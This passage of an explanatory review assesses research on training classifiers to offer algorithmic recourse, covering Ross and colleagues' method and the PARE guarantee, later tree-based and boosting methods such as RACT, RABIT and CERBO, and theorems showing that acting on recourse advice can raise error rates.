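On Compas, training seems to have made the model more lenient. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that the share of people it approves rose from about 72% to about 98%. The perfect recourse rate after training therefore describes only about ten refused people per test set, since most of the others who might have needed recourse were now approved. On Bail, the ordinary model already approved about 95%, so its recourse rate of 0.317 is also based on only about 25 people per test set.

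The Adult dataset provides the best evidence for the method. The share of people approved stayed near one third, while the recourse rate among those refused more than doubled. However, half of those refused still had no recourse that either search could find, and the model made about a quarter more errors. Whether the added recourse justifies the extra errors depends on whom the errors harm, which these measures don't show. *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies that found it hard to guarantee recourse for everyone without losing accuracy.

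### The guarantee in practice

PARE concerns the approval-or-recourse rate, the share of all people who are approved outright or have recourse. It does not by itself bound the recourse rate among the refused. On Bail, the ordinary model had an approval-or-recourse rate of 95.2% with fast search, above the 95% target, yet that search found recourse for none of the people the model refused.

The guarantee protects refused applicants less when the bank refuses fewer people. If $\epsilon$ is 0.05 and the bank refuses 30% of applicants, at most 5% of all applicants can be refused without recourse, so at least 83% of those refused have it. If the bank refuses 5% or fewer, PARE's guarantee holds even if none of them have recourse. To avoid this, a lender could apply the same statistical method only to refused applicants, although lowering the threshold would then also change who counts as refused.

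In a separate experiment, Ross and colleagues chose thresholds that met PARE with $\epsilon = \alpha = 0.05$. All the resulting models had approval-or-recourse rates above 0.97 on the test data, as expected from the theorem. The next table gives their F1 scores. The last column is the approximate score from approving everybody, calculated from the share of deserving people implied by the published results.

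| Dataset | Ordinary training with PARE | Recourse training with PARE | Approving everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.400 | 0.526 | 0.40 |
| Compas | 0.722 | 0.721 | 0.71 |
| Bail | 0.777 | 0.776 | 0.78 |
| German | 0.442 | 0.457 | 0.43 |

Once the threshold meets PARE, the special training clearly helps only on Adult. Its lead in F1 on German is 0.015, with 100 people in each test set, and it has no lead on the other two datasets. Most of these scores are close to what a bank would get by approving everyone, so F1 is a poor way to test Ross and colleagues' conclusion that meeting PARE often lowers performance only a little.

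On Adult, where the measure is more informative, meeting PARE lowered the recourse-trained model's F1 from 0.636 to 0.526. Relaxing both levels to 0.25 raised it to 0.613. The ordinary model's F1 fell from 0.697 to 0.400, so the guarantee reduces F1 much less on this dataset when the model is trained for recourse.

### Which features people could change

All these recourse rates depend on which changes are allowed, and some of the allowed changes are impossible. For Compas, the only actionable feature is the number of prior crimes. In one printed example, the recommended change for a defendant with two prior crimes is to have 1.333 fewer. Ross and colleagues argue that such features can count as actionable if the person can wait and apply again. Waiting can lower a count of recent crimes, or of the recent defaults that Ustun and colleagues recommended recording, but not a lifetime count.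 The perfect recourse rate on Compas therefore doesn't show that any defendant could have obtained a different result.

In the German dataset, the actionable features are age, which may only increase, and the credit given by the bank. Among adult borrowers, an increase of 0.75 standard deviations in age likely means waiting several years. The supplement describes a column called "personal_status_sex" as the credit given by the bank, so it is unclear which feature the model used.

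The actionable features for Adult, education and weekly hours, are more sensible. In the printed example, the applicant needs 1.397 more years of education and 2.921 more working hours a week. She might manage that, but it is a lot to do to get a loan, and the method doesn't account for the time it would take.

Ross and colleagues describe the Bail data as bail outcomes from two US state courts between 1990 and 2009, but cite Schmidt and Witte's 1988 dataset, *Predicting Recidivism in North Carolina, 1978 and 1980*. That dataset covers people released from North Carolina prisons in the years ending in June 1978 and June 1980, and has nothing to do with bail. Its variable names match the features that Ross and colleagues list, so they probably used it and gave it the wrong description, perhaps that of the bail data in the ROPE paper.

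If so, the two actionable features are years of schooling and the number of rules a prisoner broke during the sentence just served. The second can no longer change once the prisoner is released. The model also uses the length of the follow-up period, which runs from a prisoner's release to the date in April 1984 when researchers searched the records for new imprisonment. That length describes how the study worked, and no court could use it to judge a person.

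### Checks on the quality of recourse

Ross and colleagues recognise that a person could follow the model's advice, get the loan and still fail to repay. They could not test this directly, because nobody knows how applicants with altered features would have behaved. They instead used a causal method from *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) that accounts for how changing one feature can change others.

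In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a bank approves a loan when salary plus five times savings reaches 225,000 dollars. An applicant earns 75,000 dollars and has 25,000 in savings. If a raise left her savings unchanged, she would need a salary of 100,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to 85,000 also adds 3,000 to her savings, so she qualifies.

Ross and colleagues applied this method to the German dataset, the only one of theirs with a suitable causal model, and ran it on 20 random splits. The share of refused people with causal recourse rose as $\lambda$ increased. This supports the claim that the training helps even when features affect one another. It doesn't show that the recourse would improve repayment, since the causal model describes how an applicant's features are related and the test measures only whether the classifier approves her. Following Karimi and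 colleagues, they also treated age as actionable.

To check whether the altered applicants looked realistic, Ross and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier to tell them apart from real people in the data. Accuracy was between 0.47 and 0.56, about the same as guessing. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the search changes only one or two features by a limited amount. A defendant's record still looks realistic if it shows one crime instead of two, but a defendant who has committed two crimes can't make that change.

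They also tested robustness by adding small random errors to the recommended changes. On Adult, every change found for the ordinary model still worked, compared with 86.5% for the recourse-trained model using gradient search and 84.1% using fast search. They call this a slight drop, but it means about one in seven people who nearly followed the advice would be refused again. On Compas and Bail, 100% of the changes still worked for both kinds of training. That figure is hard to interpret for the ordinary models with fast search, since that search found no recourse for them in the main results.

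When they added the same noise to people's original features, the share of unchanged decisions fell from 0.976 to 0.926 on Adult and from 0.970 to 0.920 on German, and rose slightly on the other two datasets. A model that changes its decision in response to smaller efforts will also change it in response to smaller errors, so some loss is to be expected.

To measure racial disparity, they compared the shares of white and non-white people who were either approved or had recourse on Adult, Compas and Bail, with each model's precision fixed at 0.65. The training narrowed or reversed the gap that favoured white people on Adult, and it did not widen the existing gap on Compas or create one on Bail. Because this measure includes people approved outright, it does not show whether white and non-white people had equal chances of recourse once refused.

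A final experiment applied the training to film reviews, where "recourse" meant replacing one noun or adjective with an antonym so that a classifier would rate a negative review as positive. The recourse rate among reviews rated negative rose from 0.239 to 0.950, while accuracy fell only from 0.875 to 0.862. In the paper's example, the best replacement changes the complaint that *Solaris* has "no emotional pulse" to "no unexcited pulse", which does not make the review more favorable.

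## What later research found about training models to offer recourse

Ross and colleagues' method relies on the slope of the model's score, but decision trees have no useful slope. A tree sends each applicant through a series of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, the endpoint that gives the decision. Tree-based models predict well on the kind of tables that banks and courts keep, so much of the follow-up work adapts the idea to trees.

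### Decision trees and forests

Kanamori and colleagues cite the 2021 paper as showing that reasonable recourse does not always exist. They note that its method does not directly apply to trees, so they did not compare it with their own method, RACT. They instead tested RACT against ordinary trees and trees that use only actionable features.

An ordinary algorithm grows a tree by repeatedly picking the question that best separates the two classes. RACT picks the question that minimises

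$$\text{error rate} + \lambda \cdot \text{share of people who cannot reach an approving leaf},$$

where a person can reach a leaf if an allowed change within a set budget would take her there. In their example, two trees both refuse an applicant who has two existing loans. One tree would approve her if she reduced that number, while the other would require a different loan purpose or more education. RACT favours trees of the first kind.

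A second step switches some leaves from refusal to approval, starting with those that help the most people per added error, until a chosen share of the training sample can reach an approving leaf. Kanamori and colleagues then derive a safety margin for new applicants and note that the resulting guarantee is equivalent to PARE. For a tree with 100 refusing leaves and 8,000 training examples, the margin is 6.7 percentage points at 95% confidence, so guaranteeing recourse for 80% of new applicants means providing it for 86.7% of the sample. However, the proof seems to need a fresh sample, because it counts the ways of relabelling one fixed tree, and RACT grows that tree on the same sample. Ross and colleagues avoid this problem by setting their threshold on held-out data.

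Forests, which combine the votes of many trees, use only the first step. The table compares ordinary forests with RACT forests. The cost of a change is the largest shift in any one feature, measured in population percentiles.

| Dataset | Average cost | Share of changes that work under a causal model |
|---|---|---|
| FICO (credit) | 45 → 28 | 0.316 → 0.648 |
| Compas | 30 → 23 | 0.599 → 0.721 |
| Credit | 29 → 17 | 0.669 → 0.964 |
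| Bail | 76 → 42 | 0.174 → 0.539 |

Kanamori and colleagues report similar accuracy for the two methods on almost all the datasets. Their main measure of recourse is the approval-or-recourse rate, which a model can raise by approving more people. On the Credit data, the trees that used only actionable features approved everybody and so scored 100%. As in the 2021 experiments, some of the allowed changes are impossible, such as a Compas defendant reducing the number of juvenile felonies on record or a former prisoner in the Bail data losing years of schooling.

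### Boosted trees and a requested recourse rate

Gradient-boosted models add up the outputs of many small trees, each correcting the ones before it. Kanamori, Kobayashi and Takagi (2025) extended the approach to these models in *Learning Gradient Boosted Decision Trees with Algorithmic Recourse*, with a method called RABIT. Like the 2021 method, RABIT adds a recourse term with a fixed weight to the training objective.

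Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026), in *CERBO*, found that this weight is hard to use because the share of refused people with recourse jumps over a narrow range of weights, and that range differs between datasets. They also prove that training cannot select some good models at any weight. Suppose three models have error rates of 10%, 14% and 16%, and leave 100%, 50% and 0% of refused people without recourse. A lender who wants at least half of refused people to have recourse should choose the second model. But it beats the first only if the weight is above 0.08, and the third only if the weight is below 0.04, so training never selects it. The same argument applies to $\lambda$ in Ross and colleagues' objective if training finds the best model for each value.

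A lender using CERBO sets a target recourse rate, and the algorithm adjusts the weight after every tree to approach that rate. This requires a quick way to prove that a person has recourse. For each tree in turn, CERBO picks one branch that she can feasibly reach, then considers only changes that keep her there. Adding up each tree's lowest score in the remaining region gives a guaranteed minimum. If that minimum is high enough for approval, she has recourse.

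A failed proof does not show that a person has no recourse. Hossain and colleagues solved a sample of cases exactly and found that 79% of the people refused by CERBO models had recourse, but the quick proof confirmed it for only 57%. They cite a 2024 method by Kothari, Kulynych, Weng and Ustun that determines whether any allowed change would reverse a refusal, as Ustun's earlier solver did for linear models.

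CERBO's guarantee, unlike PARE's, covers only the people the model refuses. The lender trains several models, counts how many refused people in a held-out sample could make a change that would get them approved, and calculates a cautious lower limit for the true share. It then deploys the most accurate model whose limit meets the required share. Across six datasets and two effort budgets, CERBO could guarantee recourse to 70% of refused people in 11 of 12 settings, compared with 2 for RABIT. The true share fell short in 0.4% of simulated deployments, below the permitted 10%.

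### Counterfactuals that resemble real people

In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) work with neural networks, as Ross and colleagues did. They describe the 2021 method as one of two closely related approaches and say it deliberately makes a model susceptible to changes that lead to approval. Their own training stops some of those changes from working.

During training, the method searches for counterfactuals for a sample of people. The model then learns to give real members of the desired class higher scores and the counterfactuals lower ones. These two effects balance out as the counterfactuals come to resemble real people. The method also saves versions of each counterfactual from early in the search, when it has barely changed, and trains the model not to change its decision on them. If a feature cannot change, such as age, the method ignores any difference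 in that feature between the counterfactual and the real person. In a simple linear setting, this provably makes the model rely relatively less on that feature.

The next table compares the method with ordinary training on four datasets. Distance is the average gap between a counterfactual and real members of the desired class.

| Dataset | Change in distance | Change in cost with age fixed | Share of searches that succeed |
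|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −0.2% (not significant) | −4% (not significant) | 0.99 → 0.68 |
| California housing | −11% | −44% | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Credit-card default | −10% | +18% | 1.00 → 0.72 |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −66% | 1.00 → 0.94 |

The first two measures leave out the people for whom the search failed. Altmeyer and colleagues do not regard the lower success rates as a shortcoming, because longer searches would find more solutions and some of the lost solutions may have been useless in practice. For a refused applicant, though, a drop from 0.99 to 0.68 is a large loss unless the missing advice was worthless. Their main experiments do not include the 2021 method, which they cite as a precedent for using an ordinary network as the baseline.

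### Approval without repayment

On the FICO data, an ordinary boosted model was 72.8% accurate, and 9% of the people it refused had recourse within a total shift of 10 percentiles. A CERBO model was 71.9% accurate, and 91% of the people it refused had such recourse. Both accuracies were measured on applicants before they acted on any advice. If most refused applicants make a small change and win approval, the model may be much less accurate for them after the change.

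Suppose a bank refuses 100 applicants, 30 of whom would have repaid. Fifty of the 100, with the same mix of good and bad risks, follow advice that gets them approved but does not affect whether they repay. About 35 of the 50 default. The bank originally made 30 mistakes, all wrongful refusals. It now makes 50, because it has 35 bad loans and still refuses 15 people who would have repaid.

Training can produce such advice when the rules about effort have gaps. On the Adult data, CERBO approved or offered recourse to 99.9% of people under RABIT's cost measure. Hossain and colleagues do not count this result, because that measure treats raising capital gains from 0 to 1 as taking almost no effort. They also acknowledge that reversing a decision does not necessarily improve the real outcome the model is meant to predict.

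Ross and colleagues recognised the same risk but could not test it. Kanamori and colleagues warn that easy recourse for people who cannot repay "might cause a serious financial crisis in the future". They answer that a lender can lower the share of people guaranteed recourse, but doing so does not select those who would repay.

Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, turned the objection into theorems. They consider two extremes. In the "defiant" case, people change their features but their chance of repaying stays the same, even if they followed the advice in good faith. In the "compliant" case, their chance of repaying becomes that of people who already had the new features. If the original classifier is the most accurate one possible and advice takes people exactly to its cut-off, the error rate rises by

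$$\begin{aligned}
\text{defiant:}\quad & P(\text{follow, would default}) - P(\text{follow, would repay}),\\
\text{compliant:}\quad & \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{follow}) - P(\text{follow, would have repaid}),
\end{aligned}$$

where "follow" means that the bank refused the person and she then followed its advice. In the example, the defiant increase is $0.35 - 0.15 = 0.20$, or 20 mistakes per 100 refused applicants. The compliant increase is $0.25 - 0.15 = 0.10$. So errors rise even when the advice works and each follower's chance of repaying improves from 30% to 50%. The reason is that the bank was fairly sure about these people when it refused them, and at the cut-off it can only guess.

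Whether the compliant result is a real harm depends on what one measures. If a repaid loan earns the bank as much as a default costs it, the bank breaks even by lending to 50 people who each have an even chance of repaying, just as it would by refusing them all, but 25 people receive loans they can repay. The error rate still rises, because correctly refusing a bad risk counts as a success. In the defiant case the bank does lose money, because 35 people default and only 15 repay.

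The defiant result also needs fewer assumptions. Errors rise whenever most of the refused people who follow the advice would have defaulted, even if the classifier is not the best possible. The compliant result depends on advice that moves people only to the cut-off or near it, but Ross and colleagues' fast search moves them as far as the allowed changes permit, which may be well past it. Fokkema and colleagues reply that such methods avoid the problem only by luck, because they don't check the chance of a good outcome at the new position.

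They assume the compliant case in all their experiments. They tested ten classifiers on census data, each with three ways of generating advice, and the average error rose in 28 of the 30 combinations. For one small neural network, it rose from 16% to between 25% and 28%. The exceptions were a boosted model, whose error fell from 15% to 5% with Wachter's method, and a decision tree, whose error fell slightly. Nobody followed the advice in these tests, so a separate classifier estimated what people's outcomes would have been, and it may be unreliable for unusual combinations of features.

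A bank that expects people to follow advice could also raise its standards. If applicants can add £5,000 to their income and the old cut-off was £35,000, the bank could require £40,000 and still lend to the same people. Applicants earning between £35,000 and £40,000 would then have to earn more to get a loan they would previously have received outright. Fokkema and colleagues prove that in the defiant case this strategy can restore the original error rate, so recourse only adds work. In the compliant case errors can fall, because borrowers become safer. PARE would not capture the extra burden, since it treats immediate approval and recourse as equivalent.

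One response is to recommend only changes that improve the true outcome. Fokkema and colleagues credit König and co-authors with methods that guarantee such improvement, and borrow their example of cough drops, which may change a Covid classifier's answer without curing the infection. König and co-authors' methods move people closer to the compliant case and would prevent the worst result in the loan example, but the error rate could still rise.

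### Advice that expires

Following advice takes time, and Upadhyay and colleagues note that a routine model update can make the advice ineffective before the applicant returns. PARE doesn't protect against this because it covers only one model with one threshold.

Bad advice is especially likely to stop working once the model is retrained. If 35 of the 50 people in the loan example default, their records enter the bank's data, and a retrained model may learn that the recommended change does not predict repayment. It would then reject the next people who make that change. Training for recourse could lead the model to keep approving them, resulting in more defaults.

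Lakkaraju, who co-wrote that work on model updates, has since returned to recourse. Fokkema and colleagues cite her 2023 study with Gao on recourse and social segregation. *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2024) presents a method for estimating how hard each feature is to change. People struggle to put a number on this, so they compare features in pairs instead. The method then applies the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into a ranking with scores. Better estimates could keep a recourse method from treating a hard change as easy, but they would not show whether the change helps anyone repay.

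### Agency as a reason for recourse

Ross and colleagues argue that recourse may be necessary in some settings because it gives people agency over decisions that affect them. Defenders of recourse can use this argument to answer the theorems about error, because an error rate doesn't account for whether a person is permanently shut out. If a bank refuses a woman a loan because she defaulted ten years ago, she may deserve some way to qualify again, even if offering one makes the bank's predictions slightly worse.

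The argument is most convincing when the recommended change also makes repayment more likely, as paying off other debts might. Otherwise, the applicant gains control over the bank's decision but may end up with a loan she cannot afford. Fokkema and colleagues are stricter, and consider recourse unsuitable for broad adoption unless it is beneficial nearly all the time. They suggest looking instead at contestability, which lets people challenge a decision on common-sense, moral or legal grounds. That would help someone the bank wrongly refused, but it would do less for someone whose refusal was justified and who wants to know how to qualify later.
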